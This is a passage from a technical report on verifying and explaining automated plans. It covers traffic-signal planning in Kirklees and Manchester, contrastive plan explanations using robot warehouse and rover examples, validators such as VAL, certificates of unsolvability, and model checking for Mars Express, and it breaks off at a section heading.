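As with the rover's stale battery figure, a validator would accept all three plans, including the empty one, because it would check them against the incorrect problem instance. An explanation would rely on the same instance. If an operator asked why the planner had done nothing about road 1, the answer that the road held only 15 vehicles would correctly explain its decision. That answer would help an operator who could see the queue on a camera, but it would mislead one who had only the sensor reading.

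Checks on the input can catch some errors. Bhatnagar and colleagues give examples of impossible states written in correct PDDL+, such as a negative flow, a maximum green shorter than the minimum, or a road holding more vehicles than its capacity. A planner may still produce a plan from such a state, and the team found little software for detecting one. A capacity check would have flagged the 300 vehicles in the Manchester test, but not 15 vehicles on a road with room for 54, which is a plausible count. The Kirklees software therefore also applies correction factors for undercounting and checks for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

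Another safeguard is to compare the plan's predictions with the actual traffic. Antoniou and colleagues proposed doing this about every five minutes and making a new plan if the two differed significantly. On a longer plan, this should reveal an incorrect turn rate, since the road would empty more slowly than predicted. It is less likely to reveal a sensor that always undercounts, because the same sensor would supply the comparison data.

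### Limits that the planner cannot override

The errors above cause delay. The domain model gives the planner no way to give green to conflicting streams of traffic or to change the lights before vehicles have cleared the junction, either of which would endanger people more directly. The planner can only move a junction to the next stage in a sequence that engineers have defined, and it cannot shorten an intergreen.

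The signals provide a separate safeguard because, according to Bhatnagar and colleagues, they must follow strict regulations and will ignore any command from the planner that breaks them. El Kouaiti, Percassi and colleagues, in *PDDL+ Models for Deployable yet Effective Traffic Signal Optimisation* (2024), describe the planner as a plug-in and say that an existing, extensively validated system checks and carries out its plans. Neither paper lists the rules that the signals enforce, but American manuals give examples of how such limits work. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* treats minimum green time as a setting of the signal controller, the equipment that operates the lights, and bases it on what drivers expect and how long a queue needs to clear. *Chapter 3 Signals*, from Florida's transport department, says that a conflict in the signal displays makes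 a junction switch automatically to flashing lights.

| Limit | In the planner's model | Outside the planner |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting greens | Planner can choose only the timing of predefined stages | In Florida, a conflict triggers flashing lights |
| Minimum green | Planner cannot end a stage earlier | A controller setting in FHWA's manual |
| Intergreen | Planner cannot change it | Fixed in the Manchester data; varies within fixed limits in Kirklees |
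| Length of the whole cycle | Missing from the 2017 model, added later | Set by regulations |
| Plan suits the actual traffic | Depends on the problem instance | The signals' safety limits do not cover this |

A cycle is one complete run through a junction's stages. El Kouaiti and colleagues explain that the 2017 model could not effectively enforce the minimum and maximum cycle lengths that regulations require. This problem resembles the rover's missing arm rule. A later model replaced the action of ending a stage with actions that lengthen or shorten it, so that the planner could keep track of the whole cycle.

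Under this division of work, the planner mainly handles efficiency, while the signal system provides most of the protection against collisions. The distinction matters in European law, which has special rules for AI used as a safety component in road traffic. Bhatnagar and colleagues also rely on it. They think their method of building problem instances could be transferred to other applications, but that life-critical ones would need much more work to ensure the data were correct and safe.

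An inefficient signal plan can still be unsafe when every light obeys the regulations, because a queue may grow back onto a fast road or delay an ambulance. In the Manchester tests, the planner shortened a stage only if that helped to reach its goal, so junctions where it didn't help ran each stage to its maximum length. Pedestrians at those junctions could have faced the longest waits the settings allowed, and the goal didn't take pedestrians into account.

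### What the engineers required

In Manchester, the partners decided to pursue field trials because the planner's strategies produced savings in both simulators. The engineers who ran the signals in Kirklees had more specific requirements, and El Kouaiti and colleagues report two that emerged from trials.

First, the existing control system could not accept arbitrary timings. Engineers had to upload a set of fixed configurations at least a day ahead, and the planner could only choose among them. For a junction with three stages, for example, one configuration might give them 20, 20 and 50 seconds, and another 20, 50 and 20.

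The second was that every junction had to use the same cycle length, which the engineers specified as 90 seconds. Drivers on a main road can meet a series of green lights if the junctions stay in step, and unequal cycles would put them out of step.

El Kouaiti and colleagues wrote three new domain models that met these requirements. The one that worked best kept each configuration for at least four cycles, or six minutes. Its plans contained at most 33 changes, compared with up to 98 when the planner could choose again after every cycle. The plans worked better when the configurations came from SCOOT's history than when the researchers invented them. On one weekday morning, for instance, the simulated corridor carried about 1,089 vehicles with historical configurations and 738 with invented ones. The historical configurations also had the advantage of having already been used on the street.

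The team compared these plans with SCOOT's recorded timings for six periods on two days in January 2022. When it used configurations from the same weekday and time in the previous year, the planner left the corridor less congested than SCOOT did in all six simulations and moved more vehicles in five. The comparison somewhat favors the planner, because SCOOT had only one result for each period, while the planner solved five versions of each problem with different goals and the published result is for the version that moved the most vehicles.

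### A concert and later deployments

The planner's best-known trial on real roads took place on 20 June 2023, when the band Muse played at the stadium in Huddersfield. Concertgoers were arriving as commuters left the town, so the corridor had heavy traffic in both directions. An earlier version of the planner, which was not restricted to fixed configurations, produced a strategy that traffic engineers then changed by hand so that the existing system could run it.

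El Kouaiti and colleagues later compared the two versions and found that the edited strategy moved about 1,628 vehicles through the corridor, compared with about 1,493 for the original, and produced less congestion. The improvement may have come from SCOOT rather than the engineers' judgement, because SCOOT could skip optional stages, such as pedestrian crossings, when nobody was waiting. The planner's original strategy had to include them all.

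Mauro Vallati, who leads the research, told Traffic Technology Today in 2024 that the trial had reduced the number of queuing and delayed vehicles by 60%. The team compared the corridor with another under normal control and with earlier events. Highways News' *Simplifai-ing complex traffic challenges to help improve local communities*, an article about the company that sells the system, reports that congestion before the concert fell by more than 8% and delays afterwards by up to 68%, relative to similar events. These figures suggest a benefit, but they describe one evening, and the crowd size, weather and routes people chose may have differed from those at the earlier events. The figures also don't measure safety, and collisions at a junction are too rare for one evening to show whether the strategy affected them.

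The concert strategy was also less responsive than the design for Kirklees suggests. Vallati explained that SCOOT's sensor data took a few hours to become available, so the team ran its simulation the day before and uploaded the settings it expected to need. This gave engineers time to inspect and edit the strategy. Vallati hoped eventually to change junction settings immediately from live data, provided the settings had been validated as correct and safe, but people would then have much less time to read them.

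Other cities have since tested or adopted the system. Hull City Council estimated that it would shorten peak journeys on one road by 19%, and ran a week-long live trial there in February 2024. By May 2026 the system was in commercial use in Blackpool and Glasgow and due to start in Sheffield, according to the University of Huddersfield's *AI traffic management system expands into China with granting of new patent*.

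Researchers have continued to improve the planner. *A Domain-specific Heuristic for PDDL+-based Traffic Signal Optimisation* (Doria, Percassi and colleagues, 2026) reports a search method that finds plans much faster and works with several versions of the model. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Flexible and Deployable Models* (Castellanos-Paez, Percassi and Vallati, 2025) notes that PDDL+ models also let engineers simulate and compare scenarios.

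### Watching a plan without its reasons

Vallati contrasts the planner with black-box machine learning systems because its model explicitly represents how traffic moves. Antoniou and colleagues call its strategies readable. Each line gives a time, a junction and a stage to end. In one example, five junctions all change at 130 seconds. An engineer can see when each stage will end, but not which queue led the planner to choose that time.

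Bhatnagar and colleagues write that existing validators mainly report whether a plan is valid, without identifying why an invalid plan fails or suggesting a correction. This is a particular problem in PDDL+, because a plan lists only the planner's actions. The processes and events that move the vehicles are missing from it or hard to follow.

*Traffic Signal Plans Explorer* (Doria, Percassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows the effects of a plan on a web page. The page draws the road network and colours each road from green when empty to red when full. Users can play the plan, step forwards and backwards through it, and look up the settings of any junction. In the example at the start of this section, they could watch road X fill up and traffic on road 1 stop, which would show them why the next junction needed a longer green. They would have to find this connection themselves,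 since the tool does not answer questions about the plan.

The Explorer can also show a plan in SUMO, the simulator Infohub used for its independent check in Manchester. The Explorer's software moves vehicles between roads according to the turn rates in the planner's own problem instance, so its animation is not an independent check. If one of those rates is wrong, the animation will still show the traffic clearing as planned.

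Doria and colleagues intend the tool for both traffic experts and non-specialists, but they report no tests with either group, so it is unknown whether it would help an engineer notice a faulty sensor reading or choose a better strategy. They plan to let users modify plans in a later version, which would suit the way engineers worked before the Huddersfield concert, when they changed the planner's strategy themselves.

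## Contrastive explanations: asking a planner for the alternative

A display like the Traffic Signal Plans Explorer can show an engineer what a plan will do, but not what a different plan would have done. In *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), Cashmore, Collins and colleagues proposed using the planner to find out. When a user asks why the plan does A rather than B, their software runs the planner again with B required, and the user compares the two plans. They call this a service because the software is a wrapper around the user's existing planner.

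The literal answer to such a question is usually that the planner's search gave A a better score. Magazzeni, one of Cashmore's co-authors, calls that answer "quick (and useless)" in the slides *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service*. Asking the planner for a second plan that uses B shows the user what would be lost by choosing B, or that B does not lead to the goal.

### From a question to a second plan

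The process has six steps:

1. The user picks a question from a menu of standard forms and fills in the actions it concerns.
2. The software turns the question into a constraint and adds it to a copy of the domain model and problem instance.
3. The original planner solves the constrained task.
4. A plan validator checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The software shows both plans, with the actions it kept, removed and added, and the difference in cost.
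6. The user stops, or asks another question about either plan.

Cashmore and colleagues describe a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must scan a shelf before either robot can unload a pallet there, and it cannot scan while carrying a pallet. Only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. In the planner's 20-minute plan, Tom scans shelf 6 and drives on to shelf 1 without the pallet that has to go there. Jerry later moves both pallets. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick up the pallet at shelf 6.

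The software replaces Tom's departure with "load the pallet", and the planner generates the rest of the plan. In the new plan, which takes 23.5 minutes, Tom loads the pallet and immediately puts it down again. This satisfies the constraint but isn't what the user meant. The user then asks why Tom doesn't deliver the pallet to shelf 1. This time Tom scans both shelves, goes back for the pallet and delivers it, and the plan takes 21.5 minutes.

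The display lists four added actions, four removed ones and a time difference of about 1.5 minutes. A user can now work out that Tom could not take the pallet along on the first trip because shelf 1 still needed scanning, but the display doesn't state this reason.

Even that 1.5-minute difference depends on whether the model allows Tom to leave before a scan finishes. In the published alternative, Tom drives off a thousandth of a minute after starting each one-minute scan, while in the original plan Tom waits for the scan to finish. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same approach, the robots set up shelves instead of scanning them. Tom finishes each job before leaving, and the same alternative takes 23.5 minutes, which is 3.5 minutes longer than the original plan rather than 1.5.

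### Turning questions into constraints

The planner needs no changes, because the software writes each constraint in PDDL as an extra fact. Let *G* be the goal, and let pre, eff⁺ and eff⁻ be the preconditions and effects of an action, as before. In slightly simplified form, three of the constructions are:

| Question | Extra fact | Changed actions | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is *a* not in the plan? | *done*, false at the start | eff⁺(*a*) ∪ {*done*} | *G* ∪ {*done*} |
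| Why is *a* in the plan? | *unused*, true at the start | eff⁻(*a*) ∪ {*unused*} | *G* ∪ {*unused*} |
| Why does *b* come before *a*? | *ready*, false at the start | eff⁺(*a*) ∪ {*ready*}, pre(*b*) ∪ {*ready*} | *G* |

The first construction forces *a* into the plan, since only *a* can make *done* true. The second forbids *a*, because *a* makes *unused* false and no action can make it true again. The third allows *b* only after *a*.

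Forbidding an action can reveal its purpose. In the warehouse plan, Tom moves from shelf 1 to shelf 2 after finishing all its work, which looks pointless. When that move is forbidden, the best plan the planner finds takes 23.5 minutes, because Tom would be in the way when Jerry arrived with the pallet.

The ordering constraint can produce a less expected plan. Krarup and colleagues asked why Jerry unloads the pallet at shelf 6 before the one at shelf 1. The planner kept Jerry's delivery to shelf 1 but gave the other delivery to Tom, and the plan took 27.5 minutes. The constraint stops Jerry from unloading at shelf 6 first, but it doesn't require him to unload there at all. A user who wants Jerry to make both deliveries must also force both actions.

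Other questions concern timing. The software confines an action to a time window by adding a precondition that is true only then. To delay an action, it combines this precondition with the forcing constraint. When Krarup and colleagues had Tom set up shelf 1 at least eight minutes later, Tom blocked Jerry's way and the last delivery finished 7.5 minutes late.

The question about Tom's departure needs a different method because it concerns one point in the plan. The software simulates the plan up to that point, applies the user's action, and has the planner plan from the resulting state. If another action, such as Jerry's drive, is still under way, the software schedules that action's effects for when it should end.

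Krarup and colleagues write Π × φ for the model Π with the constraint φ added, and require every plan for Π × φ to be a plan for Π too. The validator in step 4 checks this in practice. It can also detect when the user's action violates a condition while another action is still running.

A user can ask only about actions, facts and objects in the planner's model, and must use the same names for them as the planner does. A question such as "why did it take so long to move that pallet?" cannot be translated directly into the model's terms, although a user can approach it by asking about a series of time windows.

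### Asking about the rover's arm

The faulty rover model from the start of this report does contain a "stow arm" action, so an operator can ask about it. The planner has returned "drive, photograph", and the operator asks why "stow" is not in the plan. The goal becomes {photo taken, *done*}, and three plans now reach it with three actions and 7 units of energy:

- stow, drive, photograph
- drive, stow, photograph
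- drive, photograph, stow

The model gives the planner no reason to prefer the first plan, and the other two would damage the arm, as the original would. If the planner returns either of those, the operator has to ask a second question about why the rover drives before stowing the arm. The resulting ordering constraint rules out both harmful plans.

The display now shows one added action and one extra unit of energy use. To an operator who knows the arm rule, this strongly suggests that the model lacks it.

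To filter out answers like the one in which Tom picks up a pallet and puts it down, Cashmore and colleagues suggest a further test, which checks whether the user's action is redundant, meaning that the plan would still work without it. Krarup and colleagues built a stricter version into the constraint itself. The software marks every fact that the user's action makes true. If a later action needs a marked fact, the software also marks the facts that action makes true. The constraint requires a marked fact to be part of the goal.

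In the rover model, "stow" marks the fact "arm stowed". No other action has that fact as a precondition, so the mark goes no further and the constrained task has no solution. Stowing the arm can never help to take the photograph. Once an engineer adds the missing precondition to "drive", the mark passes from stowing to driving to the photograph, and a plan exists. Krarup and colleagues designed the test to give users more satisfying alternatives, but it is more useful to someone checking a model when it fails.

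An operator who approves "drive, photograph" without asking a question learns nothing from the service. An operator who asks but doesn't know the arm rule may end up worse informed, because the comparison presents both plans as valid and the harmful one as having the lower plan cost.

Software could generate the questions instead. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions to test the planner's speed, and a reviewer could have a program try every unused action in turn. But most unused actions in a large model are irrelevant to the task, and a person would still have to recognise the one that mattered.

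Krarup and colleagues note that the operator's constraint applies to only one task and may not give a satisfactory plan for a different starting state or goal. If the operator accepts the safe plan and tells no one, the next day the planner will again propose driving with the arm out.

### The user's own planner and model

Cashmore and colleagues insist that the alternative come from the planner and model that the user already relies on. These users are responsible for authorising a plan, and the riskier or more expensive it is to carry out, the more they need to trust it. According to Magazzeni's slides, a supervisor will reject an explanation that comes from a planner other than the one in use, or that is based on a model other than the one the company's engineers developed and verified.

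Neither source cites a study of supervisors, but the rule has a good technical justification. If a different planner produced the alternative, a difference in plan cost might be due to the planners rather than the plans. If the alternative came from a simplified model, it might not work in the full one.

The rule also means the two plans share every fault in the model and the problem instance, such as the rover's stale battery figure, and the validator will accept both plans. The service therefore cannot replace independent checks like the Remote Agent's separate requirements or the traffic simulators in Manchester.

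Cashmore and colleagues say they assume a correct model with no uncertainty, and refer readers to model reconciliation for other cases. Magazzeni's closing slides are more ambitious and list understanding why models "might be wrong" as a use of explanation. The rover example shows that explanations can help with this when the user knows the missing rule.

### What the drilling industry reported

Cashmore and colleagues give oil-well drilling as their example of a safety-critical use of planning. They cite a 2018 talk by Derek Long, who co-wrote the 2017 list of questions and had joined the drilling company Schlumberger, now SLB.

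The University of Strathclyde's *Application of autonomous intelligent (AI) planning in drilling services industry automation* reports that the company field-tested POPF, the planner that Cashmore and colleagues used for the warehouse, in 2016 and 2017 and then built a commercial successor. Its toolkit also includes VAL, the validator that the explanation service uses in step 4. By 2020 the system was working on 27 rigs, or 28 according to King's College London's *AI planning research enables Schlumberger to achieve long-term goal of drilling automation*.

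Both universities wrote these accounts to demonstrate the impact of their research, and the accounts focus on speed and money. Strathclyde estimates a saving of $300,000 per well and King's at least $500,000. On safety, they report that automatic control follows procedures more consistently, and that the system makes a new plan or shuts down when execution goes wrong. In a separate article from King's College London, Long says that human drillers often push the tool harder because they don't fully understand the risks. These safety benefits are plausible, but neither university gives accident figures or mentions explanations of plans.

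Krarup and colleagues, who cite a 2018 talk by Long, report that during early development, users mostly asked about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct and that they understood it. As users came to trust the model, they asked more about particular actions and the alternatives to them. The abstract of Long's talk, on the page for ICAPS's *Scheduling and Planning Applications woRKshop (SPARK)*, covers introducing planning into a company and teaching people to write models, but doesn't mention such questions.

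Krarup and colleagues give no examples or counts, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, the drilling users first dealt with errors in the model, by asking general questions that a contrastive service does not answer. The service fits the later stage, when people already trust the model and want to understand a plan.

Contrastive explanations are better suited to reviewing a plan before execution than to making decisions on a working rig. *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations*, from Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, describes a hypothetical system that drills autonomously on uncertain data, where a lack of insight makes it hard for drillers to intervene in time. Those drillers could not wait several minutes for a planner to work out an alternative.

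### When there is no plan to compare

Sometimes the alternative a user asks about leads to a dead end, and showing this can answer the question. In the 2021 version of the warehouse, if Tom loads the pallet at shelf 6 before setting up the shelf, both robots are carrying pallets and no shelf is ready. Neither robot can set up a shelf while loaded, so neither can ever unload.

Usually the user sees only that the planner has found no plan, as the Remote Agent's testers did. Krarup and colleagues leave the explanation of such failures to other work and review several approaches. Some planners can issue a certificate, a proof of unsolvability that another program can check, but Krarup and colleagues find these unsatisfying as explanations. A certificate proves that no plan exists but doesn't identify what to change.

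Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010) look for an "excuse", a change to the task that would make it solvable. Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) simplify the task until the planner can solve it. They then find landmarks, facts that every solution of the simplified task must make true at some point, and check which of these become unreachable as the simplifications are undone. Eifler and colleagues (2020) derive properties that all possible plans share, which can show that two goals conflict.

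SLB uses a related method. SLB's *Autonomous Operations* (2021), a post by one of its researchers, describes a system's knowledge as a set of rules *R* that should all hold in a state *S*. When they don't, the software looks for two things:

- A **minimal conflict** is a set of rules that cannot all hold in *S*, although they could if any one of them were dropped.
- A **minimal diagnosis** is a set of rules whose removal makes the rest consistent with *S*, where removing only some of them would not be enough.

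Crosscheck's search for clashing constraints on Perseverance was a search for a minimal conflict.

Take the rover with the corrected model and 6 units in its battery. Stowing the arm, driving and photographing need 7, so there is no plan. The approaches would give an operator different information:

| Approach | Result for the rover |
|---|---|
| Excuse | With one more unit of energy, a plan would exist |
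| Simplified task | Ignoring energy, the rover must stow its arm, reach the rock and take the photograph; with 6 units, it can do only the first two |
| Shared properties | Every plan that reaches the rock leaves at most 1 unit |
| Minimal diagnosis | Drop the goal of a photograph, or drop the rule about the arm |

In the last row, dropping the arm rule counts as a valid repair because driving and photographing then use exactly 6 units. The definition doesn't distinguish safety rules from preferences, so a valid repair can drop either. Engineers would have to mark the rules that nobody may drop, and they can only mark rules that are already in the model.

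According to SLB's post, automating the response to failures may also take ten times the effort of automating normal operation. SLB sorts failures into those the system can recover from automatically, those it can diagnose for a person to resolve, and those that people have to investigate from scratch. It aims to move as many as possible into the first group.

### Slow answers and poor alternatives

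Each question requires another run of the planner, and the extra constraint may make the task harder. Krarup and colleagues measured the effect on planning time using 840 generated questions about 12 tasks, including stacking crates, running lifts and scheduling astronauts. They allowed three minutes per run, or six for the slowest task. For each task, the median increase was under four seconds. Individual results ranged from 117 seconds slower to 245 seconds faster. Planning can be faster with a constraint because it can steer the planner away from a fruitless part of the search.

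The planner found no plan in time for 86 of the questions, about one in ten. Questions that forbade an action had the highest failure rate, at 30 out of 120. Some of those actions may have been necessary for any plan, but the planner had not proved any of the 86 questions unsolvable. A user who receives no alternative therefore cannot tell whether the suggestion is impossible or the planner needed more time.

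When the planner does return an alternative, it may not be a good one, because POPF does not guarantee the best plan for either the original or the constrained task. Part of the difference between the two plans may therefore come from luck in the search. On one crate-stacking task, a randomly chosen constraint led to a plan about 85 time units shorter than the original, which took 256. A user's question can lead to a better plan in this way, which is a benefit of the method. But if the planner finds a poor plan containing the user's suggestion, the comparison will make a good suggestion look bad.

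When a question concerns a single point in the plan, the software keeps every step before that point, even though the planner chose those steps to prepare for a different action. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting plan may be inefficient. Forcing the new action and forbidding the old one gives the planner more freedom, but the new action may then appear at a different point in the plan.

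Krarup and colleagues tested the effect of asking several questions in a row by adding up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 tasks. The planner could still solve 20 of the tasks with all 12 constraints in place. When it failed, the cause was usually one particularly difficult constraint rather than the number of constraints.

### Systems with continuous change

The warehouse model has actions that take time, but nothing in it changes continuously. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* extends the approach to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as traffic draining from a road. It keeps the basic method of building a hypothetical model from the question, planning again, and showing the contrast. The thesis adds questions about how often an action occurs and whether the whole plan could be shorter.

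Software can answer the question about duration by binary search, the method Crosscheck uses to find a step. It sets a deadline, plans again, and adjusts the deadline until it finds the shortest duration. At the junction in the traffic section, the planner cleared road 1 in 156 seconds. A binary search would try deadlines of 78 and then 117 seconds, fail at both, and eventually reach 155 seconds. No plan can be faster, because the road needs 135 seconds of green and the first green can last only another 116, so the plan must include a red of at least 20 seconds.

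This reasoning requires knowing that each failure means there is no plan. No algorithm can decide this for every hybrid system. The thesis therefore uses bounded reachability analysis, which computes which states the system could reach within a set limit and checks whether any of them satisfies the goal. The calculation allows a small numerical tolerance, 0.01 in the tests. If the goal is unreachable even with that tolerance, no plan exists within the limit, though a longer one might.

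Two more methods explain why a hybrid task has no solution. The first follows the possible routes to the goal and uses linear programming to find an irreducible infeasible set, the numerical counterpart of SLB's minimal conflict. The second finds waypoints that every route must pass through, splits the task at those points, and uses reachability analysis to find the impossible part. On a road network, this could show an engineer the junction where a plan must fail.

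### Putting the difference into words

Cashmore and colleagues' display leaves the user to work out why the plans differ. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, generate a description in words. In their example, a robot receives an ambiguous request, "can you bring me a drink?", and has a valid plan for each of several drinks. It must either choose one and justify the choice or ask the person to decide.

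The software stores facts about the plans in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. It uses logical rules to compare the plans' cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and to infer which plan is better overall. A second program retrieves the facts on which the plans differ and turns them into text, at a level of detail the user can choose. Its explanations were shorter and less repetitive than those of an earlier program that was not designed to contrast plans.

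Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues mention risk of injury to people as another quality that developers could add, but the three they implemented do not measure safety. If the software compared the rover's two plans, it would say that "drive, photograph" has a lower plan cost and one fewer task than the plan that stows the arm first, and give these as reasons for choosing it.

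## Formal checks and built-in safeguards

An engineer who knows the rule about the rover's arm can write it down separately from the domain model. Then nobody has to think of the right question at the right moment, because a program can check a single plan, or every plan the model allows, against the rule, and another program can enforce the rule while the rover carries out the plan.

### How a validator works

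VAL, the validator that Parkinson used on calibration plans, began as a referee for a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, explain how it handles actions that take time. VAL splits each action into a start and an end, and sorts all of these by time. At each point it then does three things:

1. It checks the conditions that had to hold since the previous point.
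2. It updates any quantities that have been changing continuously.
3. It checks the preconditions of whatever starts or ends at that moment, and applies the effects.

After the last point, it checks the goals.

The first step is hardest when a quantity follows a curve. Suppose a rover's battery must stay above 7 units during a four-hour activity, and its charge after *t* hours is *t*² − 4*t* + 10. The charge is 10 units at the start and end but only 6 in the middle, so checking only the ends would miss the problem. VAL instead solves *t*² − 4*t* + 10 = 7, which gives *t* = 1 and *t* = 3, and reports that the condition fails between those times. Howey and colleagues needed such calculations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose batteries recharged from sunlight while its equipment drew power. VAL has also covered the processes and events of PDDL+ since 2006, according to King's College London's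 *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

When a plan fails, VAL can list the conditions that would have to change. For the buggy plan "photograph, drive", it would report that "at rock" must be true before the photograph. People then choose an action that makes it true, unless only one action could. This explanation is useful for invalid plans, but the plan that damages the rover's arm is valid in the faulty model, so VAL would not suggest any changes to it.

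### Trusting the checker

Planners use shortcuts and estimates for speed, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a faulty plan. A validator is a smaller program that only has to follow one given sequence of actions. If the validator is correct, any plan it accepts is valid, whatever bugs the planner has, so engineers can concentrate on getting the validator right.

VAL itself had bugs. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that it could confuse the fact "P OA OB" with the fact "P O AOB". The confusion probably arose because the two are identical without spaces. VAL could therefore accept a plan whose precondition was false. The competition's test problems had never exposed this bug.

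Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a new validator with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first wrote a mathematical definition of a valid plan in 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. They then wrote a faster version, which ran about as fast as VAL, and proved that it accepts exactly the plans that satisfy the definition. The proof does not cover the code that reads the input files, and people still have to judge whether the definition matches PDDL's intended meaning. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to plans with durations.

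### Proving that no plan exists

When a planner reports that no plan exists, engineers can still check its answer if it also returns a certificate. One kind of certificate is a set of states that includes the starting state, has no action leading out of it, and contains no state that satisfies the goal. Together, these properties prove that the goal cannot be reached.

Take the rover with the corrected model and 6 units of energy. Three states are enough:

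| State | Actions the model allows | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| At base, arm out, 6 units | Stow | Second row |
| At base, arm stowed, 5 units | Drive | Third row |
| At rock, arm stowed, 1 unit | None, since a photograph needs 2 units | – |

For larger tasks, a planner can describe the set with a formula instead of listing its members. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) writes the proof as linear inequalities over true-or-false variables, which an existing, formally verified checker can process. The same method can prove that a plan is optimal. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers tasks in which actions take time. Many solvers first ground the task, replacing general rules with every specific case, and an error in this step could undermine the later proof. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026)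 addresses certificates for grounding.

An engineer could use a certificate to confirm that no plan existed when the planner gave up, which the Remote Agent's testers often could not do. A certificate would not have helped with most of the late failures on Deep Space 1, because the planner ran out of time without proving anything. Like a validator's verdict, a certificate is only as reliable as the problem instance it is based on.

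### False alarms from a model checker

Engineers can also check a whole domain model before anyone plans with it. They write a safety rule, and a model checker such as SPIN searches for a counterexample, which is a sequence of actions that breaks the rule. NASA used SPIN on the Remote Agent's executive.

Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, point out that many counterexamples are false alarms. In their first example, starting a microwave oven with its door open causes an error, so a model checker returns "start oven" as a counterexample. But a planner whose goal is to heat food would close the door first, because starting the oven with the door open wouldn't heat it.

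A less obvious case comes from earlier research on a system that collected data. Every plan had to include five data-collecting activities. The data went into a buffer with room for four blocks, and two other activities could empty it. In SPIN's counterexample, both of these ran while the buffer was still empty, so after four blocks were collected there was no room for a fifth. But the planner's goal was to schedule five, so it would never have returned this sequence. An engineer who took the alarm seriously might have added constraints that ruled out good plans, or introduced a new fault.

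Shrinah and Eder's remedy is to include the goal in the check. If *p* is the safety rule, *g* is the goal and F means "at some point", the model checker tests

¬(F ¬*p* ∧ F *g*)

In words, no sequence of actions both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. Every action is also blocked once the goal holds, because a planner would stop there.

Their main example is a diver who has to photograph a place next to the entrance of an underwater cave and return to the surface. The diver can carry four oxygen tanks, uses one for each swim or photograph, and can surface only at the entrance. The safe plan needs three tanks, for the swim out, the photograph and the swim back. The rule is that the diver must never be away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. Shrinah and Eder ran four versions of the check:

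| What the check included | Sequence it found |
|---|---|
| Rule only | Take one tank, enter, swim to the site |
| Rule, with the photograph as the goal | Take two tanks, enter, swim, photograph |
| Rule, with photograph and return as the goal | Take four tanks, complete the dive, then enter again and swim to the site |
| The same, with actions blocked after the goal | None |

The first sequence achieves no goal that a planner would be given, and the third breaks the rule only after the work is finished. The final check found no unsafe plan. Shrinah and Eder got the same result with an ordinary planner. They gave it the goal of completing the dive while breaking the rule, and it searched until it had ruled out every possibility.

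They treat the second sequence as a false alarm too, because a proper goal includes the diver's return, but this is less reassuring. Nothing in the model stops a diver from running out of air. The model is safe only because the goal requires the diver to return to the surface, which a stranded diver cannot do. An operator who forgot to include the return in the problem instance could receive a fatal plan. An engineer might therefore want to act on this alarm by adding a rule to the model that prevents divers from running out of air.

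Shrinah and Eder also limit their guarantee to planners that never return plans with unnecessary steps. Their check can still find some of these plans, because blocking actions after the goal does not prevent a detour before it. For instance, if the oven could recover from an error, the check might return a plan that starts the oven with the door open, resets it, closes the door and starts it again. This would be a valid warning for a planner that sometimes takes unnecessary steps.

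### One problem instance at a time

This method raises fewer false alarms, but each check covers only one starting state and one goal. Engineers would need another check for a diver who has two places to photograph or who finds a spare tank in the cave. Shrinah and Eder expect this to be manageable where an application has few goals, but the starting state can vary much more. Perseverance's planner ran about 16 times per Martian day, each time from new conditions, so engineers could not have checked every instance in advance. They would have to run the check alongside the planner or choose representative cases, as the Remote Agent's testers did.

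The search can also become very large. In one experiment, Shrinah and Eder used four counters that each ran from 0 to 31, which gives 32⁴ (about a million) states. They chose this size to stay within 10 gigabytes of memory. A fifth counter of the same size would multiply the number of states by 32. When an error came before the goal, including the goal made the search longer because SPIN had to continue from the error until it reached the goal. When there was no error, SPIN examined fewer states than in an ordinary check because it could stop at the goal.

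### Rules outside the model on Mars Express

The planner MrSPOCK drafts activities for Mars Express, a European Space Agency spacecraft orbiting Mars, three months at a time. It places science near the lowest point of the orbit, maintenance around the highest, and communication with Earth in between. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) explain in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* that the domain model contains only some of the mission's rules. For example, maintenance must happen every two to five orbits, but only MrSPOCK's search program enforces this. A plan could therefore satisfy the model and still break the rule.

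Cesta and colleagues built software that translates the model for two model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL. It takes seconds to do a translation that can take weeks by hand. Each timeline becomes a small machine that moves between states such as "science" and "maintenance". An additional machine, the observer, moves to a failure state if the others violate a constraint. Engineers can check the model alone, for instance to confirm that communication with Earth always eventually follows science. They can also add a finished plan and check that the observer never reaches its failure state.

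The plan check exposed a previously unknown bug in MrSPOCK's optimiser, which could put the wrong number of orbits between maintenance windows. The model checker returned the steps that led to the violation, and the team used them to trace the fault to the optimiser and correct its settings. An explanation based on the domain model could not have revealed the bug, because that model did not include the spacing rule.

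The timing tests used plans of one to ten days, with 45 to 335 tasks. UPPAAL was faster than NuSMV, partly because it has a built-in representation of time. Checking a full three-month plan would be a much larger job.

### Four layers on Earth Observing-1

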